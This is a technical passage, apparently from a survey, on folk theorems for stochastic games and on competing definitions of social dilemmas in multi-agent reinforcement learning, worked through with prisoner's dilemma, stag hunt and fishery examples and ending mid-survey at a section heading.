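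In the best of their equilibria for a standard climate model, countries keep the carbon stock at a low level. If it rises slightly above that level, all of them emit more and the stock drifts up to a much more polluted steady state. Near the low level, a single country could still reverse the rise, but it doesn't want to. In a calibrated example, the best equilibrium closes 50% to 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and the optimum.

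Jaakkola and Wagener also prove that the linear equilibrium, which researchers concentrated on because it is easy to compute, is the worst of those in which a country's prospects vary continuously with the stock. The 11% gain in the fishery is therefore a gain over one particular Markov equilibrium. In games where players can make threats that depend on the stock, such a comparison may greatly exaggerate the value of memory.

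Countries can also get stuck in an equilibrium worse than the linear one when the carbon stock is high. If all the others emit heavily, no single country can stop the stock from rising, so it may as well emit heavily itself. Renegotiation is as much of a problem here as it is for Cave's boats, because each of Jaakkola and Wagener's equilibria has some starting stocks from which all the countries would prefer to abandon their current path.

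### Folk theorems for stochastic games

The fishery's formulas are simple enough to check by hand. For other games, we would like a general result like the folk theorem for repeated games, by which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above the minmax. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) proved such a result for players who see each other's actions. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) and *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) independently extended it to players who see only public signals of those actions. Both appeared in journals in 2011.

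In a stochastic game, the players' average payoffs depend on how often they visit each state, and a player's minmax payoff reflects the others' ability to move her into bad states. The theorems cover games with finitely many states and actions that meet three further conditions.

First, for very patient players, the feasible average payoffs and the minmax payoffs must be the same from every state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto guarantee this with a condition called irreducibility, which requires that, whatever one player does, the others can give the game some chance of eventually moving from any state to any other. The state at the time of a deviation then has almost no effect on the distant future, so the others can use the same rewards and punishments whatever state the deviation leads to.

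In the proof, players follow stationary policies until the state returns to its starting value. They then review the signals they have seen along the way, and what they do next depends on the result. No player can avoid the review by keeping the game away from the starting state, because irreducibility ensures that the others can bring it back.

Second, the set of payoffs above the minmax must have as many dimensions as there are players, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for repeated games.

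The third requirement matters when players can't see each other's actions. Each action must lead to a different pattern of signals, so that a deviation leaves statistical evidence, and the evidence must distinguish one player's deviation from another's. Suppose the boats' crews could see only the fish stock, and its growth varied randomly from year to year. A low stock would suggest overfishing but wouldn't show which boat was responsible, so the crews could respond only with punishments that hurt both.

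The state can provide evidence of a player's hidden choice. Hörner and colleagues give an example with two players and two states, in which player 1 alone acts in state 1 and player 2 alone acts in state 2. The acting player can be selfish, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or generous, which gives her 0 and the other player 3. The other player doesn't see the choice, but the state stays the same with probability 1/10 after a selfish choice and 9/10 after a generous one.

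A player who looks only at the state will always be selfish, because she gets more immediately and makes the game more likely to move to the other state, where she gets at least as much. Both players then average 1. If both were generous, each would average 1.5. Patient players can sustain this by tracking how long each state lasts, because a player who keeps leaving her own state quickly has probably been selfish. If both choices led to the same transition probabilities, there would be no evidence of selfishness, and 1 each would be the only equilibrium payoff.

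An irreducible game always meets the first requirement, but some other games do too. Hilbe and colleagues' main game is not irreducible, because a player who always defects keeps both players in state 2. But patient players can achieve the same average payoffs from either state, and a partner who always defects holds a player to 0 in both. The folk theorem of Hörner and colleagues therefore applies.

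The condition also depends on how we describe the state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that an irreducible game can stop being irreducible if we add the last period's actions to its state. For example, a player who always defects prevents the state "both just cooperated" from ever occurring. The lamp that stays on forever after a defection also breaks irreducibility. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore prefer the smallest state space that still captures every difference in payoffs, transitions and signals, which is similar to Maskin and Tirole's coarsest grouping.

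### Irreversible changes

Fudenberg and Yamamoto observe that any game played once is also the first period of a stochastic game with two states, the second of which is absorbing, meaning that the players can never leave it. If two players play the prisoner's dilemma once and then receive nothing forever, they will defect no matter how patient they are.

An irreversible change of state can make cooperation unsustainable even if the players continue to make choices. In one game from Hilbe and colleagues, the first player to defect alone profits forever. A partner who always defects can hold a player to a payoff of 0, and mutual cooperation gives both players more than that, so patient players could sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated game. In this game they can't at any discount factor below 1, because the first lone defector can never be punished.

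The theorems do not cover the fishery either, because it has infinitely many possible stocks and an empty sea stays empty. Either boat can empty the sea alone, so the other cannot guarantee a return to any earlier state. Cave's construction shows that the boats can still sustain the joint optimum when δ is high enough. In the good-state and bad-state game, the irreversible change is what deters defection. An absorbing state therefore rules out the general argument, but players may still be able to cooperate.

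Similar difficulties arise when players cannot see the state. Yamamoto (2014), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, proves a folk theorem for players who see each other's actions but get only noisy information about the state. His condition ensures that the payoffs available to patient players don't depend on their initial beliefs about the state. As in the other theorems, this leaves players free to choose the future rewards and punishments they need.

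### Players with a given discount factor

All these theorems describe what happens as δ approaches 1. For any given payoffs, they guarantee that some δ is high enough, but the required δ can be very close to 1. Suppose two players repeat the usual prisoner's dilemma, except that in each period, with probability 1/10, all the payoffs are ten times as large. The players see the stakes before they choose and cannot influence them. This game is irreducible and meets the theorems' other conditions.

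Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available. It lowers a player's payoff by 2 in each ordinary future period and by 20 in each high-stakes one, an average of 3.8 per period. Defecting in a high-stakes period raises her payoff by 20 immediately, so cooperation in every period requires 3.8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, or δ ≥ 0.84. If the players cooperate only when the stakes are ordinary, δ ≥ 0.53 is enough. If instead one period in a hundred had stakes a hundred times as large as usual, full cooperation would require δ ≥ 0.98. The folk theorem applies to both versions of the game but does not give the threshold for either.

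For a fixed δ, Fudenberg and Yamamoto characterize the equilibrium payoffs from a given state as the largest set in which players can generate every payoff by playing until the state next returns and then continuing with payoffs from the same set. This result holds without irreducibility, but it gives a condition the set must satisfy rather than a formula for the set. Researchers have developed numerical methods for particular games. In their 2010 talk slides, *Recursive methods in Stochastic Games*, Hörner, Takahashi and colleagues wrote that "very little is known" about equilibrium payoffs in discounted stochastic games.

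There is also more than one way for δ to approach 1. In the theorems above, players become more patient while the chance of a change of state in each period stays the same, so they expect to pass through every state many times before discounting matters much. This assumption is a poor fit for a fishery where boats choose their catches daily but a collapsed stock takes decades to recover.

Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, make the periods shorter instead. Players discount a year as heavily and the state changes as often per year as before, but players can react to each other more and more quickly. The starting state now matters even in the limit, because players may spend a large part of the time they care about in it. The theorem also allows absorbing states, as when a firm permanently captures a market through a technological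 breakthrough.

Pęski and Wiseman have to define sustainable payoffs more carefully, because punishments must lead to payoffs that the players can sustain from whatever state comes next. A payoff may fail this requirement even if it is feasible and each player always expects at least her minmax payoff. They also give an example with finitely many states in which history-dependent policies sustain payoffs that stationary policies cannot. Any stationary policies that produced those payoffs would give some player less than her minmax payoff in some state.

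## Definitions of a social dilemma in multi-agent reinforcement learning

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma by almost any definition. Researchers who train agents on richer games need a definition that also works when a game has thousands of possible screens and no action is labelled "cooperate". They have proposed several definitions, which don't all classify even the repeated prisoner's dilemma the same way. This is mostly because the definitions differ in which policies players may use and which policies count as cooperative.

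### Greed and fear

Most of the definitions build on a test for one-shot games with two players and two actions. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, take it from earlier work by Macy and Flache. Let R, P and T stand for the reward, punishment and temptation payoffs, and S for the exploited cooperator's payoff. The game is a social dilemma if

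1. R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
2. R > S, so a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited;
3. 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, sorts the games that meet the first three conditions by greed and fear:

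| | No greed | Greed |
|---|---|---|
| **No fear** | no dilemma | chicken |
| **Fear** | stag hunt | prisoner's dilemma |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch smaller game alone. Leibo and colleagues use payoffs of R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium because a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0 instead of 1. The test therefore admits games in which players who trust their partner to cooperate will do so without threats.

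The definition even includes games without any conflict of interest. Suppose two friends each earn 2 if they meet at a good café, 1 if they meet at a bad one, and 0 if they miss each other. If going to the good café counts as cooperating, then R = 2, P = 1 and T = S = 0. This game is a social dilemma because it satisfies the fear condition, P > S, although the friends earn the same amount as each other in every outcome.

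### Policies instead of actions

Leibo and colleagues extend the test to stochastic games by replacing the two actions with two sets of policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a stochastic game together with a set of policies that count as cooperating and a separate set that count as defecting. For one policy from each set and a starting state s, R(s) is the discounted total reward that each player expects if both follow the cooperating policy from s, and T(s), P(s) and S(s) are the totals for the other pairings. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these four values satisfy the inequalities. A policy maps a player's current observation to action probabilities, so the past can affect a player's choice only through what that observation shows.

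The researcher has to choose the sets of cooperative and defecting policies. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring some aspect of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and setting one threshold for cooperation and another for defection. Policies between the thresholds belong to neither set.

In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while. Agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals behaved less aggressively, so Leibo and colleagues used their policies as the cooperating set. They took the defecting set from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They then paired policies from these sets in many versions of the game and averaged the rewards to estimate the four payoffs. Most of the versions that satisfied the inequalities were prisoner's dilemmas. In Wolfpack, a game in which agents hunt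 prey together or alone, they found prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and chicken. Some versions of both games were not dilemmas.

The same rewards can thus produce different payoff matrices when other features of the game change. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) created eight versions of a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid, which differed only in where the agents and the stag started and how the stag moved. When they built payoff matrices from the trained policies, only some of the matrices were stag hunts.

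The formulas of Leibo and colleagues also require the two players' payoffs to equal each other when both cooperate and when both defect. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) drops this restriction by stating the inequalities separately for each player.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma under different labels

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on the choice of policies. Suppose first that players can use only stationary policies. A player who cooperates with probability p against a partner who cooperates with probability q earns

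1 − p + 4q − pq

per period on average. Take any two such policies and call the one with the higher probability "cooperating". Raising her own p always lowers a player's payoff, so both greed and fear are present. The other inequalities hold too. The closest to failing is the third, where 2R exceeds T + S by the difference between the two probabilities times 3 − 2p, with p the higher probability. Without memory, the matrix is therefore a prisoner's dilemma whichever two policies we choose.

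When policies can depend on history, the type of game can depend on which policies are labeled "cooperate" and "defect". Let "defect" mean always defecting, and let "cooperate" mean grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, a defector who meets a grim trigger player earns 5 once and 1 in every later period, for a discounted average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 per period. The grim trigger player earns 0 once and then 1, an average of 0.9. Two grim trigger players earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. Defecting on a cooperator now earns less than cooperating, and the matrix is a stag hunt.

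The table gives the per-period payoffs at δ = 0.9 for this and other choices. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the partner's last move.

| Cooperating policy | Defecting policy | R | T | P | S | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Always defect | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | Always defect | 3 | 3.11 | 1 | 0.47 | prisoner's dilemma |
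| **Grim trigger or tit-for-tat** | Always defect | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.9 | stag hunt |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Suspicious tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.63 | 1 | 2.37 | no dilemma |

In the last row, two suspicious tit-for-tat players defect forever, but a suspicious player and an ordinary tit-for-tat player take turns defecting. Players who take turns do better than under mutual defection, so there is no fear, and worse than under mutual cooperation, so there is no greed. All four rows use the same game and discount factor.

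The grim trigger row also changes with the discount factor δ. The temptation payoff is 5 − 4δ and the exploited player's payoff is δ, so the matrix is a prisoner's dilemma when δ is below 1/2 and a stag hunt when it is above. As δ approaches 1, the payoff a player loses by trying to cooperate with a defector approaches zero. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that her partner uses it too.

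If the cooperating set contains several policies, the result can depend on how often each occurs. Suppose it contains unconditional cooperation and grim trigger. A defector earns 5 per period against an unconditional cooperator and 1.4 against grim trigger. If more than 4/9 of the cooperators are unconditional, the defector's average payoff exceeds 3 and the estimated matrix is a prisoner's dilemma. With a smaller share, the matrix is a stag hunt.

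When this method labels a game a "prisoner's dilemma" or "stag hunt", the label therefore describes the game together with two sets of policies. An agent that sees only the current screen can't play grim trigger unless the screen records past defections, so the labels are less arbitrary. Once agents have memory, researchers who report the matrix also need to report whether their cooperators retaliate.

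### More than two players

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with many players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a Schelling diagram instead, which shows how much a player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other players who cooperate. As before, the researcher chooses the cooperating and defecting policies, and each policy maps the current observation to actions. The game is a dilemma if

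- everyone cooperating pays more than everyone defecting;
- everyone cooperating pays more than being the only cooperator;
- defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), or when many others do (greed), or both.

Their printed formulas write the lone cooperator's payoff as that of a cooperator in a group with zero cooperators, which is a contradiction. Counting only the *other* cooperators fixes this, and they read their own diagrams for two-player games that way.

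The table gives the values of a Schelling diagram for the four-player common pool from earlier, repeated with δ = 0.9. Contributions are 1 and the multiplier is a constant 1.6, so each contribution returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. Cooperators contribute unconditionally in the first two rows, while in the last two they stop contributing forever once anyone fails to contribute.

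| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate unconditionally** | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Defect on unconditional cooperators** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| **Use grim trigger** | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| **Defect on grim trigger players** | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

When cooperators cooperate unconditionally, defecting always yields a payoff 0.6 higher than cooperating. When they use grim trigger, cooperating yields a higher payoff if all three other players cooperate, and a slightly lower one otherwise. Grim trigger therefore changes the four-player game in the diagram from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as it did the two-player game in the matrix.

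*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) presents the two-player and many-player definitions side by side. It also describes the minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everybody defected. That number is three when the pool includes unconditional cooperation.

The many-player definition has no counterpart to the condition 2R > T + S. If we raise the temptation payoff T in the prisoner's dilemma from 5 to 7, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 each, which is more than they would get by always cooperating. This game would still be a dilemma under the definition from Hughes and colleagues, but not under the matrix test.

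They also define an *intertemporal* dilemma, in which defecting is best over a short enough horizon, whatever the others do. The repeated prisoner's dilemma fits this definition even if cooperating means playing grim trigger. Against grim trigger, without discounting, defecting earns 5 in the first period compared with 3 for cooperating, but over three periods it earns 7 compared with 9.

Hughes and colleagues studied two games, Harvest, where overpicking stops apples from growing back, and Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the water supply. To obtain the policies for their diagrams, they altered the games, preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest and removing some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup. They write that the resulting diagrams prove the environments are social dilemmas. The diagrams establish this only for the trained policies, because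 policies that respond to defection could produce different curves, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperative policies that are not an equilibrium

Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximize the sum of the players' rewards, rather than choosing them by hand. They define a social dilemma as a game where no cooperative policies form an equilibrium. Their policies depend only on the current state.

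Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition excludes the stag hunt, because mutual cooperation there maximizes the sum and is an equilibrium. It also excludes the game with two cafés and the first variant of the good-state and bad-state game, where always cooperating is an equilibrium at δ = 0.9, though under the matrix test that variant is a stag hunt.

Whether the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition depends on which kind of cooperative policy they mean. They call policies cooperative *from a state* if those policies maximize the sum of rewards when play starts there, and *perfectly cooperative* if they do so from every state. Their definition of a dilemma mentions only "cooperative policies".

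Suppose the state is the one-period record described earlier, which starts at mutual cooperation. Two grim trigger players then cooperate forever and earn a total of 60 at δ = 0.9, the highest total possible. Their policies are therefore cooperative from the starting state, and they also form an equilibrium, so the game is not a dilemma if policies need only be cooperative from that state.

Lerer and Peysakhovich cannot have intended the weaker reading, since they use grim trigger as an example of how players can reach cooperative payoffs within a dilemma. That reading would also make their phrase "solvable social dilemma" a contradiction. A dilemma is solvable if some equilibrium reaches the cooperative payoffs. Any policies that reach those payoffs from the starting state are cooperative from that state, so under the weaker reading a solvable game would have a cooperative equilibrium and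 could not be a dilemma.

The definition works if it refers to perfectly cooperative policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to always cooperate, even after a partner defects. Two players who use it are not in equilibrium, so the game is a dilemma at every δ. This fits Lerer and Peysakhovich's explanation that someone who commits to always cooperating can be exploited. They also note in a footnote that grim trigger players don't cooperate "at *every* state".

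Under this reading, the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma remains a dilemma when players have memory, but memory changes the classification of some other games. For example, when the temptation payoff is 7, the total payoff is highest if exactly one player defects in each period. Without memory, this requires one player to always cooperate and the other to always defect. That is not an equilibrium, because the exploited player would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting.

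Now suppose the players remember whose turn it is to cooperate, and a player who defects on her turn keeps the turn in the next period. Cooperating earns her 0 now and 7 in the next period, while defecting earns her 1 now and delays the 7. Cooperating is at least as good for her when δ is at least 1/6. The other player has no reason to deviate, since defecting earns him 7. Exactly one player defects after every history, so the policies are perfectly cooperative. They are also in equilibrium, so the game is not a dilemma when the players have memory.

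A refusal here delays the player's reward without lowering the total the players plan to earn from then on. This kind of punishment is impossible in the usual prisoner's dilemma, because only mutual cooperation maximizes the total and it always splits the total equally. Lerer and Peysakhovich exclude games like the one with turn-taking when they construct their agent, by assuming that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and divide the rewards the same way.

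### The worst equilibrium and the best

A social dilemma can also be defined by the price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total reward divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) call a stochastic game a dilemma if this ratio is greater than 1. The policies they consider depend on the current state.

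In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, the highest total payoff is 60. In the worst equilibrium, both players always defect and the total is 20, so the price of anarchy is 3. Memory doesn't change this ratio, because it neither removes this equilibrium nor adds a worse one.

The price of stability is the same ratio computed with the best equilibrium instead. Without memory, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability is also 3. With memory, two grim trigger players reach the full 60, and it falls to 1.

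*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of the folk theorem, which match these ratios. Optimists note that repetition makes good outcomes possible in equilibrium, while pessimists note that it can also make the worst equilibrium worse. Memory therefore cannot raise the price of stability or lower the price of anarchy if the stationary equilibria remain available and the highest total stays the same.

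Pai and colleagues also show that memory does little to improve even the best equilibrium when players see only noisy signals that reveal almost nothing about any one person's action. At a given discount factor, every equilibrium then consists of approximate equilibria of the stage game. Such signals arise naturally in many games with large numbers of players.

The ratio based on the worst equilibrium is useful for judging whether agents might settle into a bad outcome, and the ratio based on the best equilibrium is useful for judging whether threats can secure cooperation. The price of anarchy alone doesn't show whether cooperation is impossible in equilibrium or players might merely fail to reach it. For example, this ratio is 4 in the stag hunt, higher than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperation is an equilibrium in the stag hunt.

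Duque and colleagues start from a different definition for one-shot games. It requires that the highest total payoff exceed the total payoff in equilibrium, and that each player gain by defecting when all the others cooperate. They replace it because it assumes too much, for example that there is only one equilibrium. The replacement also drops the requirement that players gain by defecting on cooperators, so it includes the stag hunt, which the first definition excludes.

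A ratio can also misclassify games with negative payoffs. If we subtract 2 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, the players' incentives stay the same, but mutual cooperation now pays 1 each and mutual defection −1. The price of anarchy becomes −1, so the game no longer counts as a dilemma. The fish war has the same problem, because the logarithms of small catches are negative. For boats starting at the efficient stock of 0.45, the payoff at the joint optimum divided by the payoff at the linear Markov equilibrium is 0.95, even though the boats would be better off at the optimum. Requiring only that the best total exceed the worst equilibrium total would avoid this.

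Duque and colleagues applied their definition to InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk. With the original settings, the estimated price of anarchy was close to 1, and even extreme rewards for green investment hardly changed the outcome. The spending was so ineffective that cooperation had little benefit. When Duque and colleagues made the spending 70 times as effective, the game became a dilemma. These estimates come from trained agents, however, and training may not find the worst equilibrium.

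*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) defines social dilemmas as games in which independently optimized policies fail to achieve the best collective outcome. Agents in the paper can use their own past observations and actions. Because the definition refers to training, the same game can be a dilemma for one learning method and not for another if the two methods lead to different equilibria.

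### How much players must care about each other

Two further measures describe how much players would have to share their payoffs, or care about each other's, before cooperation became rational. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a multiple α of everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma it is 2, because a player whose partner cooperates then values cooperating at 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and defecting at 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. Unlike the price of anarchy, the selfishness level doesn't change when we add a constant to all the payoffs.

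In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) give the selfishness level of games that satisfy the matrix test as 0 if T ≤ R and (T − R)/(2R − T) otherwise. The second formula applies when an exploited cooperator gets 0. They extend the selfishness level to two-player stochastic games by taking the highest level over all the states where the chosen policies produce a dilemma, so one state with a strong temptation can determine the level for the whole game.

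In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the measure is 2 if the cooperative policy is to always cooperate, and 0 if it is grim trigger at δ = 0.9. With grim trigger, a selfish player already prefers to cooperate with a cooperator.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each player keep a share s of her reward and divide the rest equally among the others. They build on *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), which studies such transfers in one-shot games. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every player prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. With n players, it lies between 1/n, where all rewards are shared equally, and 1, where each player keeps her whole reward.

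If players cooperate unconditionally, the level in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is 0.6. A player who defects on a cooperator keeps 5s and receives nothing from her partner, while cooperating gives her 3, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. This agrees with the selfishness level of 2, at which a player gives her own payoff a weight of 3 and her partner's a weight of 2, so that her own payoff has 0.6 of the total weight.

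The two measures give different results when cooperating means playing grim trigger. The selfishness level is then 0, which corresponds to players keeping all of their reward, but the self-interest level is only 0.8. Grim trigger removes greed, but a player who expects her partner to defect still prefers to defect too unless she gives up a fifth of her reward. The self-interest level stays at 0.8 for every δ at which fear is the binding constraint, even though the amount at stake shrinks as players become more patient.

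Before applying the measure, Willis and colleagues require a game to meet three conditions. Each player's cooperation must raise the total reward whatever the others do, each player must gain by defecting against at least one combination of the others' policies, and everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The first condition is stricter than anything in the matrix test. In the grid game of Yasir and colleagues, agents who hunt together receive 25 each, an agent who collects plants receives 2, and an agent who meets the stag alone receives −1. If one agent collects plants, the other's attempt to hunt lowers the total from 4 to 1. A one-shot game with these rewards therefore counts as a stag hunt under the matrix test, but not as a dilemma under Willis and colleagues' definition.

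In complex games, they estimate the level by training agents that keep smaller and smaller shares of their rewards and finding the largest share at which the agents' total reward is close to the best possible. In one of their apple-harvesting games with seven agents, this was about 0.29. Their formal definition gives policies only the current observation, but the trained networks can store information from earlier steps. The agents could therefore in principle reward and punish each other, so the estimate may differ from the level for policies without memory.

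Roesch and colleagues likewise changed the rewards in Cleanup and Harvest and found that agents earned noticeably more in total with α = 100. They chose this value by hand because the selfishness level was too complex to calculate. At α = 100, an agent weights another agent's reward almost as heavily as its own, so the result doesn't show how little weight on others' rewards would have been enough.

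### The definitions compared

The table applies the definitions to four games. The stag hunt has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the repeated games have δ = 0.9. "With memory" means players can recall the previous period. Where the last two rows give two numbers, the first is for unconditional cooperation and the second for grim trigger.

| Definition or measure | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | One-shot stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, no memory | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, with memory |
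|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff matrix meets the inequalities** | dilemma | dilemma | dilemma | depends on the chosen policies |
| **Schelling diagram shows greed or fear** | dilemma | dilemma | dilemma | depends on the chosen policies |
| **No equilibrium in policies cooperative from the start** | dilemma | no dilemma | dilemma | no dilemma |
| **No equilibrium in policies cooperative at every state** | dilemma | no dilemma | dilemma | dilemma |
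| **Price of anarchy above 1** | dilemma (3) | dilemma (4) | dilemma (3) | dilemma (3) |
| **Price of stability above 1** | dilemma (3) | no dilemma (1) | dilemma (3) | no dilemma (1) |
| **Self-interest level** | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.6 or 0.8 |
| **Selfishness level** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 or 0 |

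## Solvable dilemmas and unsolvable ones

Patient players with memory can earn the payoffs of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so Lerer and Peysakhovich call this dilemma solvable. Some other dilemmas have no equilibrium with cooperative payoffs, however much the players remember.

### Three versions of the definition

In the July 2017 version of their paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich write of "implementable" cooperative trajectories, and they give a theorem about when players can sustain one. The players begin with cooperative policies. If anyone deviates, they switch permanently to a Markov equilibrium. The printed inequality is imprecise, but the proof works if the following holds for each player, every state s on the cooperative path and every deviating action a:

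R(s, a) + δ E[Vᴹ(s′)] ≤ Vᶜ(s).

Here R(s, a) is the deviator's immediate reward, s′ is the state her deviation leads to, Vᴹ is the value to her of the Markov equilibrium from s′, and Vᶜ(s) is the value to her of continued cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition gives the familiar threshold of 1/2.

It is not enough for the punishment to be worse than cooperation, because the deviator also keeps her immediate reward.

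The proof checks single deviations. Before anyone has deviated, the condition makes a deviation unprofitable. Afterwards the players are in a Markov equilibrium, where neither gains by deviating. As with grim trigger, the players' one-bit memory must record deviations by either player. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) restates that a finite discounted game always has a stationary equilibrium, so the players have one to switch to. Whether the threat of switching deters deviation depends only on whether that equilibrium is bad enough for the deviator.

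The October 2017 version defines a dilemma as solvable if some policies earn the cooperative payoffs by cooperating along the path of play and threatening not to cooperate in states that the path never reaches. The March 2018 version omits this definition but still uses the word, so readers must infer its meaning from context.

The definition is broader than the theorem because it doesn't require the threat to be a Markov equilibrium. It also leaves open whether the players must be willing to carry out the threat. The July theorem produces a subgame perfect equilibrium, so it is natural to require a solution to be one too. The definition also assumes that a deviation leads to a state the players would not otherwise reach. The repeated prisoner's dilemma without memory has only one state, so the players can't threaten to act differently after a deviation.

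### The harshest credible punishment

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because players may have credible punishments that are harsher than any Markov equilibrium. Suppose we add a third action, attacking, to the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Attack** | 0, −3 | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |

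Defecting is still the best reply to every action, so permanent defection is the only Markov equilibrium. If the players use it as their punishment, cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/2, as before.

Now suppose that after any deviation both players attack for one period and then go back to cooperating. If either fails to attack, they repeat the attack period. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 but loses 6 in the next period, when she gets −3 instead of 3. A player who defects when she should attack also gains 2, since she gets −1 instead of −3, and loses the same 6 in the next period. Neither deviation increases a player's discounted payoff if 6δ ≥ 2, so these policies are subgame perfect when δ ≥ 1/3. For δ between 1/3 and 1/2, the theorem's condition fails but the dilemma is solvable.

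When the discount factor δ is below 1/3, no threat can sustain cooperation. A player who always defects gets at least −1 per period whatever her partner does, so defecting on a cooperator is worth at least 5 − δ/(1 − δ). For these values of δ, that is more than cooperation is worth.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) gives a general way to find the limits of credible punishment. Abreu proved that each player has a worst equilibrium among those without randomization. Players can sustain any of these equilibrium paths by switching to the deviator's worst equilibrium after any deviation, however small, and restarting it if she deviates from that too. Friedman's earlier construction, which Fudenberg and Maskin describe alongside Abreu's, always returns to an equilibrium of the stage game, so it misses cases like the one with attacks.

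Abreu's result turns the theorem's condition into an exact test for repeated games. If we replace Vᴹ with the value of the deviator's worst equilibrium, cooperation is an equilibrium exactly when the condition holds for every deviation. If the condition fails for some deviation, no credible punishment can deter that deviation.

Punishments that start badly and end well are often called "stick and carrot". Mihai Manea's MIT lecture slides, also titled *Repeated Games*, apply them to competing firms. Under some conditions on profits, a single period of punishment can sustain the best equilibrium in which all firms behave identically. The firms have a reason to go through with the punishment because cooperation resumes afterward.

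In a stochastic game, the worst equilibrium can differ from state to state, so the punishment may have to depend on where the deviation leads. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, found a similar complication in games where players move in turn within each period. In their first example, player 1 is supposed to choose an action that gives her −1. She has two ways to deviate:

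- She can take 2 immediately.
- She can try to take 5, which player 2 can reduce to 0 at a cost of 2 to herself.

In the second and last period, both players receive the same amount, between 1 and 5. They receive 5 if player 1 has behaved as she should. If she tried to take 5 and player 2 stopped her, they must receive at least 3, or player 2 would not have been willing to accept the loss from stopping her, and at most 4, or she would have gained from the attempt. If player 1 took the 2, they must receive at most 2. No single punishment meets both requirements. But if we treat player 2's decision as a separate state, the two deviations lead to different states, and the worst equilibrium from each state is enough to deter the deviation that leads to it.

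Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) extend stick-and-carrot punishments to stochastic games in which players can make voluntary payments to each other. They show that simple equilibria, with stationary behaviour on the equilibrium path, can achieve every payoff that is possible in equilibria based on public information. They also give algorithms for computing these payoffs at a fixed discount factor.

### What solvability depends on

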